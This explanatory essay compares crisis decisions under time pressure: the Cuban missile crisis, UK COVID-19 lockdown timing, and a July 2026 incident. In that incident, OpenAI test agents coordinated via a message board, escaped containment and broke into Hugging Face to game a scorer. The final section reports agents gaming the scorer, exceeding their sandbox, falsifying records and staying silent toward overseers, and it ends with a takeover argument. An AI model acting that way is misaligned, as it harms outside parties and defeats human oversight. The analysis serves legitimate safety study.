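More time to deliberate led Kennedy to a choice that depended less on information he lacked, though it did not uncover the warheads. A plan to bomb and then invade Cuba would have been far more dangerous than its supporters realised, while the blockade was fairly safe whether or not the warheads were there. The blockade was also easier to reverse, because Kennedy could recall his ships but could not have taken back an air strike that had killed hundreds of Soviet soldiers.

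That is the best evidence that judgement contributed to the outcome. Kennedy and his advisers knew that their information was incomplete, and they chose the option that would do less harm if they were wrong. But they could not control how Khrushchev would react, or what Soviet officers out of Moscow's reach would do. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, later attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck". Acheson had a reputation to defend, since the outcome made his advice look reckless. Still, the peaceful ending does not show how likely disaster was.

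### The crisis in 31 hours

If the crisis had run ten times as fast, as in the projection of a century of technology in ten years, its main stages would have shrunk as follows:

| Stage | In 1962 | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| From the first briefing to the choice of a blockade | a little over 4 days | about 10 hours |
| From the first briefing to Kennedy's public announcement | about 6½ days | about 15 hours |
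| From the demand about Turkey to Kennedy's reply | about 10 hours | about 1 hour |
| The whole crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give Kennedy only 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's "ultimatum". That would correspond to a real delay of three hours and 20 minutes, which is too short for the exchange about Turkey. Even with the longer figure, the advisers would have had about an hour to discuss a trade that most of them opposed.

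Robert Kennedy believed that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He wrote this in a memoir that presents his brother's decisions favourably, and its editor, Theodore Sorensen, later admitted that he had removed evidence of the trade involving missiles in Turkey. But the recordings support Robert Kennedy's claim about the deadline, since the group still leaned towards an air strike at the end of the first day.

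The extra days did not improve every part of the decision. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of research on group decisions, explains that the psychologist Clark McCauley divides the decision into two parts. The advisers first decided quickly that the United States needed a tough military response, then spent most of their time carefully considering what form it should take. A group can have several days to decide and still spend very little of that time on its most important assumption.

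Faster technology would have made the missile sites ready sooner and shortened the ships' journeys, but it could also have saved time that Kennedy's advisers lost to slow communication. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took many hours to reach Washington, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Whether faster technology would have left Kennedy with less time to think depends on which effect was larger. Ten times less time is an extreme assumption. But if weapons had become ready much sooner while leaders thought at their usual speed, the first day's preference for bombing would have been more likely to prevail.

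Better preparation could have made up for some of the missing time. If Kennedy's staff had compared a blockade with an air strike in September, when he issued his warnings, they would not have had to start from nothing in October. Preparing then was the better option even without knowing that the missiles were coming.

### The submarine B-59

Kennedy's advisers knew nothing about one of the most dangerous decisions of the crisis. Four Soviet submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a private research organisation that publishes declassified documents, the American navy did not know about the torpedoes. The captains had spoken instructions to use them if an American attack made a hole in the hull.

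On 24 October the United States told the Soviet foreign ministry that its ships would drop small, harmless explosives to signal submarines to surface. The Soviet captains said in later interviews that they never received this message, although Peace News reports that the submarine B-59 received it before diving on 25 October. In any case, a crew under water could easily mistake these explosives for real depth charges.

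American warships surrounded B-59 on 27 October. The best-known account is the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Orlov led the radio-interception team on board. The batteries were almost empty, the compartments had reached 45–50°C, and men were fainting in the stale air. After about four hours, there was an especially powerful explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that war might already have begun. He then consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface instead.

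Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. According to his 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises, American ships and aircraft were shining searchlights and firing close to the submarine, and Savitsky mistook this for an attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

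According to Peace News's summary of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, two other men from B-59 remembered both moments. The navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, and a torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, both said Savitsky first ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was under water. Leonenko said Savitsky repeated the order on the surface, and the crew had started preparing to fire before Arkhipov stopped them. His account contradicts Ketov's claim that the order went no further than the tower.

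The evidence for the scene on the tower is weak. Orlov, Ketov, Mikhailov and Leonenko did not witness it. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, from 1997, he did not describe his own part and used the word "nuclear" only in reference to a newspaper headline. He presented the danger as hypothetical, saying that a blinded captain could have ordered a dive and believed he was at war. He also had a motive to play the danger down, because he thought the newspaper story was part of an effort to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' report of December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. Savitsky died without giving a public account.

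Savitsky therefore probably called for the torpedo and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him, but nobody can establish how close the crew came to firing. The rules for firing are unclear too. Peace News claims that Savitsky needed the consent of both other officers. The National Security Archive's 2022 account suggests that a captain who believed he was at war had the authority to use his weapons. An earlier National Security Archive publication says that an officer on another submarine warned the captain that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. If Savitsky needed the other officers' consent, the Soviet navy had built in some protection against a mistake, but if he could act alone, much more depended on Arkhipov happening to be aboard B-59 rather than another submarine.

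By Arkhipov's own account, it took only a couple of minutes to become clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that he would have had "less than an hour" to persuade his captain if the crisis had moved ten times faster. But the real decision in 1962 already left too little time for deliberation, and the thirteen days Kennedy had did not give the submarine's crew any more.

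In one respect, the longer crisis made such a decision more likely. The blockade brought American warships and Soviet submarines together, and each extra day gave them more chances to misunderstand one another. An air strike on the first day would have avoided this encounter, though it would have created other and probably greater dangers. Leaders who take more time to decide therefore also need to control their forces in the meantime. A torpedo could not have been called back once it was fired. It might not have led to a general nuclear war, but Kennedy would have had to respond to a nuclear attack on his navy without knowing that the captain had acted by mistake.

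### Whether careful procedure predicts better outcomes

The Cuban case suggests that careful deliberation helps, but it is only one case. The psychologist Irving Janis had a more general theory of "groupthink", the tendency of a close-knit group to seek agreement instead of examining its options critically. He developed it by comparing failures, such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, with successes that included the missile crisis.

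Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested one part of this theory on 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They scored each American decision for seven defects:

- the group considered too few options
- it considered too few of its objectives
- it did not re-examine the risks of its preferred option
- it did not reconsider options it had rejected
- it searched poorly for information
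- it used the available information selectively
- it made no adequate plans for what might go wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, the political scientist David Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban case, the best documented of the 19, and argued that new evidence showed the study's sources to be incomplete. He questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good procedure. Welch and Blight had introduced newly released transcripts of the ExComm's meetings in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Before the transcripts appeared, researchers had to depend heavily on memoirs by members of Kennedy's government, who had reason to make their own deliberations look careful.

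Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied to Welch in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. A mistake about one crisis would not by itself overturn a pattern across 19. But if the sources were misleading about the best-documented crisis, they may have been even more misleading about the others. Using the missile crisis to test Janis's theory is also somewhat circular, because he had partly built the theory from it.

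Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, later studied a different set of cases, 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the results. The way a group handled information and the way it was organised were again both related to the outcome. In an earlier study of the 19 crises, Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, had linked faulty decisions to leaders who did not stay impartial and groups that lacked methodical procedures.

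In the 2002 study, stress and time limits had very little effect on outcomes or on the quality of information processing, which counts against the argument from speed. If this holds generally, a well-organised group with little time may decide better than a badly organised group with plenty. The result fits Bundy's complaint about the lack of planning, since governments can improve their procedures before a crisis begins.

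The study covers only the deadlines that occurred in its 31 cases, so it does not show that time never matters. A much shorter deadline might prevent even a good group from consulting experts or comparing options. There is also some laboratory evidence that pressure harms thinking. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes a management simulation experiment in which greater threat increased stress and restricted how groups processed information. However, the participants were not deciding whether to go to war, and threat is not the same as lack of time.

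All these studies of real crises face the problem of hindsight. Aldag and Fuller point to evidence that people who know an outcome was bad infer that the process was bad, as Baron and Hershey also found. Asking separate experts to rate the outcomes reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the researchers who scored the procedures relied on histories written by people who already knew how each crisis had ended. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A very difficult crisis may lead to both a confused process and a bad result, even if the confusion did not cause the result.

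The samples are small as well. Suppose that 19 cases produced a correlation of 0.6 between defects and bad outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. (The figure of 0.6 is only an example.)

None of the cases ended in nuclear war, so the studies cannot measure how much good procedure reduces that risk. Their outcome ratings describe what happened, not how likely a far worse result was. If each of the 19 crises had carried an independent 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still have been about 38%. At 10% each, it would have been about 14%. A president could therefore have gambled recklessly in one of these crises and still received a good rating for the outcome.

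## The first weeks of COVID-19 and the cost of deciding late

Kennedy had thirteen days to deal with the missiles in Cuba and used them to find a better plan. But a government can have much longer and still decide too late. The British government had more than seven weeks between the country's first confirmed cases of COVID-19, at the end of January 2020, and 23 March, when it ordered people to stay at home. By then, thousands of people were catching the virus every day.

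The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response as a repeated case of "too little, too late". Most of the dates below come from the longer executive summary, reprinted in *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a post on the local blog East Devon Watch.

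### From the first cases to lockdown

The two central committees in the response were SAGE (the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies), which gave ministers a single agreed view of the science, and COBR, which coordinated the government's handling of the crisis.

| 2020 | What people knew | What advisers said | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The virus had spread beyond China and reached the UK by the end of the month | SAGE first met on 22 January | Treated the outbreak mainly as a health issue |
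| February | The crisis in Italy was growing, and the UK could test few people | In a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus | Held no Cabinet or COBR meeting during the mid-February school holiday |
| 2–8 March | The UK had 39 official cases on 3 March and 273 on 8 March | Modellers warned of more than 500,000 deaths, but SAGE advised waiting until nearer the peak before imposing restrictions | Published a plan to contain the virus and then delay its spread |
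| 9–15 March | Italy was in lockdown, and the UK had several times more cases than SAGE had thought | Hospitals would run out of capacity even with self-isolation and social distancing | Told people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| 16–23 March | Cases were doubling every three to four days, and almost 300 people had died | Intensive care in London would be full within ten days | Advised social distancing on 16 March, closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March, and announced a lockdown on 23 March |

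On 2 March, a committee of epidemic modellers warned of 500,000 deaths, according to Eastern Eye's *Special report Johnson listened to his scientists*. The count for 8 March comes from the Inquiry, as quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2025).

The government based its plan of 3 March on preparations for pandemic influenza. It assumed that the country could slow the virus but not stop it, and that the epidemic would fade once enough people had caught it and become immune. The Inquiry rejected the charge that ministers wanted to speed up the spread of infection. If a large wave was bound to come, though, it seemed sensible to save restrictions for the worst weeks. The two most senior advisers, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, also worried that people would stop complying with restrictions that lasted too long. The Inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in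 behavioural science.

On 13 March, SAGE concluded that there might be thousands of new cases a day. If the government still waited for the peak, patients would die because hospitals had no room for them, so it gave up the plan over the following days.

### The arithmetic of delay

If infections double every *d* days, then over *t* days:

**infections multiply by 2^(*t*/*d*)**

If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them about fivefold, and waiting two weeks multiplies them 25-fold. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. julesandjames (2023), a blog critical of SAGE's early advice, points out that the scientists then believed infections were doubling every five or six days. By 23 March, they estimated three to four days.

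| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0x | 25x | 20 days |
| 4 days | 3.4x | 11x | 27 days |
| 5.5 days | 2.4x | 5.8x | 37 days |

Suppose hospitals could cope with 100 times the current number of patients. If that number doubled every three days, hospitals would reach their limit in less than three weeks, but a government that assumed a doubling time of five and a half days would think it had more than five weeks to act. Doubling the number of beds would delay the limit by only three days.

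Deaths lag far behind infections in such an epidemic. In the first wave, the virus killed about 1% of those who caught it, so the two deaths recorded by 8 March suggest that about 200 people had the virus when those two caught it. If that was three weeks earlier and infections doubled every three days, there would have been about 25,000 by 8 March. Two deaths are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the three-week interval is an assumption. Still, the calculation shows how the epidemic could have been very large when the official count was 273 cases.

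### How many deaths one week cost

The Inquiry concluded that locking down on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than the actual lockdown, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) attributes the figure to a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. It probably comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021), because Ferguson co-wrote that paper and its numbers are almost the same.

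Their model divides the population by age and region and follows people as they catch the virus, become infectious, and recover or die, with separate parts for hospitals and care homes. The team fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibody surveys. They then ran it again with a different lockdown date:

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
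|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The interval for the earlier lockdown means it would have prevented between 10,000 and 33,000 of the 48,600 deaths. The Inquiry's summary gives only the central figure.

If infections grew fivefold in that week, an earlier lockdown should have prevented about four deaths in five, rather than one in two. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that people had already reduced their contacts after the advice of 16 March, which would have slowed the epidemic before the lockdown began.

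A second study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, projected how confirmed cases would have grown if both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had started a week earlier. It estimated 74% fewer cases and 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June, and a lockdown lasting 35 days instead of 69. Acting a week earlier would cut cases by 74% if they were doubling about every 3.6 days, so this result is close to the simple arithmetic. The study moved more of the measures than the Imperial one did, so its higher estimate is not a direct check on the Imperial figure.

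The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact, Johnston reports. They have a point about the wording, since the executive summary says modelling "has established" the number, while Hallett's own statement in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* says more carefully that the evidence "suggests" it. Nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown. Ferguson was also involved in the events his team modelled. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *22 November 2023* (2023) records that on 10 March he emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to an adviser in Downing Street because he was keen for the prime minister to see it.

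An earlier lockdown might also have only postponed some of the deaths. Knock and colleagues note that it would have left fewer people immune and could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions also came earlier. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they do not make it likely that the delay was harmless, because an epidemic that doubles every few days causes far more infections if it grows for another week.

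### Whether ministers could have known

A model that uses data from the whole of 2020 cannot show that ministers made a bad decision in March. But they would not have needed hindsight to order the hypothetical lockdown on 16 March, because SAGE's new assessment was available three days earlier. It is less clear that they should have ordered one in February, when their own scientists advised against early restrictions.

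In February, ministers could have expanded testing, prepared milder restrictions and planned how to end them. The Inquiry calls February "a lost month" and says stricter measures before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* goes further and calls the lockdown a failure of public health policy, because governments could have protected people in other ways. On both views, preparation mattered more than the exact date of the stay-at-home order.

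### Three causes of a late decision

Missing information explains part of the delay. At first, scientists did not know whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and data from China were unreliable. The UK also had too few tests to follow the epidemic, and by mid-March it had stopped testing in the community, which left it with even less information. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread.

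Ministers also failed to act on facts they had. They knew the worst-case figure of 80% and could see what was happening in Italy. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports later testimony from Graham Medley, a member of SAGE, that it was already clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair COBR until 2 March. The Inquiry attributes this partly to his optimism and to his scepticism after earlier disease scares, but officials had also wrongly assured him that the country was well prepared.

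Institutional procedure caused further delay. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied on the UK government to lead, and in late February the Scottish and Northern Irish governments were still discussing the virus under "any other business". The BBC reports that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. SAGE could answer scientific questions, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers had not clearly told SAGE what they wanted to achieve.

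The choice of emergency law shows how officials can build a mistaken forecast into a procedure. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, reports that on 2 March COBR considered using existing emergency powers. Officials advised passing a new law instead, because they thought the peak was probably eight weeks away and using the old powers might look like "an overreaction or failure to prepare". The new law took effect on 25 March, two days after Johnson had announced the lockdown, and contained no specific power to impose one. The government imposed the lockdown under a public health law from 1984, so it already had the legal power to do so earlier. Officials had planned the new law on the assumption that they had eight weeks, but the lockdown came after three.

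These causes need different remedies. More tests would have shown ministers how large the epidemic was, but would not have made them act on the warnings they already had. A more decisive prime minister would not have been enough either if his scientists still believed infections doubled every five or six days.

### Governments that acted earlier

Some Asian governments controlled the first outbreak better. The Independent attributes this partly to lessons Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea learned from SARS, a related disease that affected them severely in the 2000s. Their success supports the case for preparation, though their experience with SARS makes them an imperfect comparison for countries that had none.

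Scotland is a closer comparison, because in the autumn of 2020 it faced the same virus as England and had access to the same scientific advice. When cases rose again, Scotland quickly introduced strict local restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that cases then grew more gradually and Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. England chose weaker measures despite warnings and had to lock down on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown or perhaps prevented it. But Scotland had also lifted its restrictions more slowly over the summer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the timing alone achieved.

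### When waiting is worse than a false alarm

The case for acting early depends on how fast the harm grows. Where a problem causes the same damage every week, a week's delay costs a week's damage, and it may be worth waiting for better evidence. Where the harm multiplies, the extra evidence can cost more than a false alarm. A simple comparison, with hypothetical numbers, shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *H* the harm if the government acts now, *C* the cost of acting for no reason, and *g* the growth in harm during a week's wait. Assume that the wait would settle whether the threat is real. Acting now is better if:

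***p* × (*g* − 1) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C***

If *H* and *C* are equal and the harm grows fivefold in a week, acting now is better whenever the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If the harm instead doubles every six days, the threshold rises to about 45%. SAGE's early mistake about the doubling time therefore also made waiting look more reasonable than it was.

The comparison assumes that early action works, as it did for COVID-19. According to Knock and colleagues, each person with the virus initially passed it to about 2.8 others, but during the first lockdown to about 0.7, so the epidemic shrank. There is much less evidence that an early restriction on AI would prevent the harm it was aimed at.

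Someone also has to be able to recognize the warning in time. In 2020, scientists could estimate the doubling time from tests and hospital admissions, though those in Britain did so late. With AI, much of the relevant evidence may be inside companies, as it was when METR examined the speed of Anthropic's research. A harm that begins with one sudden event, such as a missile launch, may give no growing signal.

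### A grave error and a recoverable one

A delay that leads to thousands of deaths is a terrible mistake, and nothing can undo it for the dead or their families, but society could still recover. Even the modellers' worst case was far from extinction, with 80% of the UK's 67 million people catching the virus and 1% of those infected dying. That would have been about 540,000 deaths, less than 1% of the population, though the death rate among the infected could have been higher with hospitals full. The country still had its laboratories and government, and in December 2020 it became the first in the world to approve a vaccine and begin vaccinating. An engineered pathogen could be far deadlier, but the British experience doesn't show how likely that is.

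COVID-19 therefore supports the claim that poor decisions after a warning can lead to mass death, but not that such errors could be permanent. It also gives little reason to assume that people learn from a disaster as soon as they survive it. The UK's four governments repeated their mistakes in the autumn and were slow again when a more transmissible variant appeared that winter. In the spring of 2021, with vaccines available, all four finally postponed their plans to lift restrictions when another variant arrived. By then they had been through more than one lockdown, and they could correct their approach only because their earlier errors had left them able to try again.

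## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and a growing population of AI agents

Another part of the argument about advanced AI is that there will be a large population of AI agents. Unlike a virus, these agents can plan, share what they learn and look for ways around the obstacles people put in front of them. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into another company, Hugging Face. Detailed records survive of what the agents did and how their supervisors responded to earlier warnings.

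### Why the number of agents matters

Once a company has trained one capable agent, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and large numbers make rare behaviour likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past its restrictions and using it. A single agent will almost certainly stay inside them. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one gets out is:

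**1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%**

(These figures are hypothetical.) If the agents can communicate, one success may be enough, because the agent that found the way out can share it with the others.

Copies of a model also share its tendencies, so they are likely to respond to the same invitation in the same way. A criminal who needs hundreds of human accomplices, by contrast, has to persuade people with different characters and loyalties, any of whom might refuse or call the police. The copies also work day and night and write messages faster than a supervisor can read them.

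This matters much more because agents sometimes do things their developers did not intend. Developers train them largely by rewarding success at tasks, and an agent can learn to earn the reward in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI system is misaligned if its aims in practice differ from what its developers or users intended, even if it is not hostile to anyone.

### From an impossible task to a break-in

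The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on isolated computing environments to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

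Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's attempts. OpenAI gave some agents enough computing time to work for days, and an agent with an impossible task and that much time had good reason to try something else.

The fullest account of what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' work.

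OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on an internal service that the others also used. Within three hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments, and agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, others introduced digital signatures to prove who had written a message.

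Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the agents suspected that it held material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The break-in began early the next day. Once the agents could run their own commands on one of the company's servers, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They copied private data and four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack.

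Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face because they wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes.

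The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its code, so they could have received full marks without the break-in by submitting the codes they had already calculated.

The evidence for this motive is the reasoning that the models write out as they work, which may not show everything that determines their behaviour. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions as the main motive for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

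The records show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). In July, before the investigation, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

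None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that even considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of complete silence would have been about 1 in 170,000. Silence would have been reasonably likely only if each agent's chance was below about 0.25%. The agents were not independent, since nearly all were copies of the same model and could read one another's messages, and some saw no way to reach a human. But that lack of independence is why a population of copies is worrying: they could all stay silent where a conspiracy of 700 people would almost certainly contain an informer.

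Checking all this was hard because the records were too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model and one of the two that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes, tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. The investigators are confident about the scale of the agents' communication, but less confident about how impressive the teamwork was.

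### What people decided

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack or to recognise it sooner.

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were using an internal service to communicate and to probe the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
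| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the service | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and identified its own agents as the attackers |

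Testing the models without safeguards was defensible, because a developer must measure the worst its models can do to know what protection they need. But the safety of such a test depends entirely on containment, and the agents all shared a service through which they could reach one another. OpenAI could also have checked for impossible tasks before giving them to thousands of persistent agents. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

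The advice of 27 June is harder to defend. The on-call staff had some excuse, because activity that looks like hacking is normal in a hacking test. Yet they already knew that agents who were supposed to be isolated were communicating and exploring the network. Stopping the test would have cost some computing time and a delay. If a break-out would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, and a pause would prevent it, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance of a break-out is above about 1%. (The ratio is only an example.)

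Restarting on 7 July was the most serious error. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its system. It repaired the service without changing the models, some of which it had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board, although their responders had found it more than a week earlier.

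Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Staff could have seen in June that the containment had failed, even though nobody could have predicted then that Hugging Face in particular would be attacked.

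OpenAI also had the technology for a better option. It already used AI models to monitor the written reasoning of its coding agents, but it had not extended this to most research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In June, the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

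The break-in came about six weeks after the first sighting of the message board and two weeks after the June alert. Like the British ministers in February 2020, OpenAI had time to act while the problem was still small. The agents' speed mattered later. They got into Hugging Face less than three days after the evening they set up the main message board, and OpenAI did not notice anything for another eight days.

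### How long it took to find out

OpenAI learned partly by chance that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies then realised that they had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI's inquiry had started with an alert about agents from a different unreleased model, which had found material left behind by the July attackers and used it to regain control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

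OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, but it took much longer to disclose the earlier events. Fortune reports that the public learned about the agents' message board from a presentation at a security conference on 5 August. That was ten weeks after a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using one. The difference is probably because staff had not understood in May how important the discovery was, and because in July an outside victim had already announced the attack. When a misaligned agent stays inside its developer's computers, there is no outside victim to announce it, so the public depends on the company to notice the problem and report it.

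Stopping the models also took several days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. Wider pauses in training came later.

### Christiano's argument about takeover

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed this danger in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He spoke for himself, not the foundation. In the version of the lectures by Christiano and Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours, he says that if his listeners or Donald Trump wanted to stop the AI systems after a takeover, they would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the American military.

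He argues that developers reward models for high scores, and that capable models increasingly get them by cheating. When developers punish the cheating they detect, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. AI is also beginning to speed up AI research, which could produce much more capable systems within a year or two. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Humans would be an obstacle to whatever such systems were trying to achieve, because humans could still correct them or switch them off. If the systems tried to remove that obstacle, they might succeed through hacking, political persuasion, robots or new weapons.

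OpenAI's investigation supports the first step, though the later steps are forecasts. During training, some models earned rewards after cheating or breaking into parts of their environment, which reinforced this behavior. In one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack, the model tried to probe forbidden parts of the system more often as training went on.

In its summary introducing the lectures, 80,000 Hours says the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. Agents found a way to communicate, recruited others, escaped from their environment and steadily gained more access, and some later took control of computers that ran their own tests. The main differences, according to 80,000 Hours, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

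How reassuring this is depends on how large a step it would be from deceiving an automated scorer to deceiving people. One view is that the step is small, because the agents treated security checks, logs and the scorer as things to get around, and human supervisors are another kind of check. Many agents also put the group's project above their own success, so a future group might do the same for a more dangerous project.

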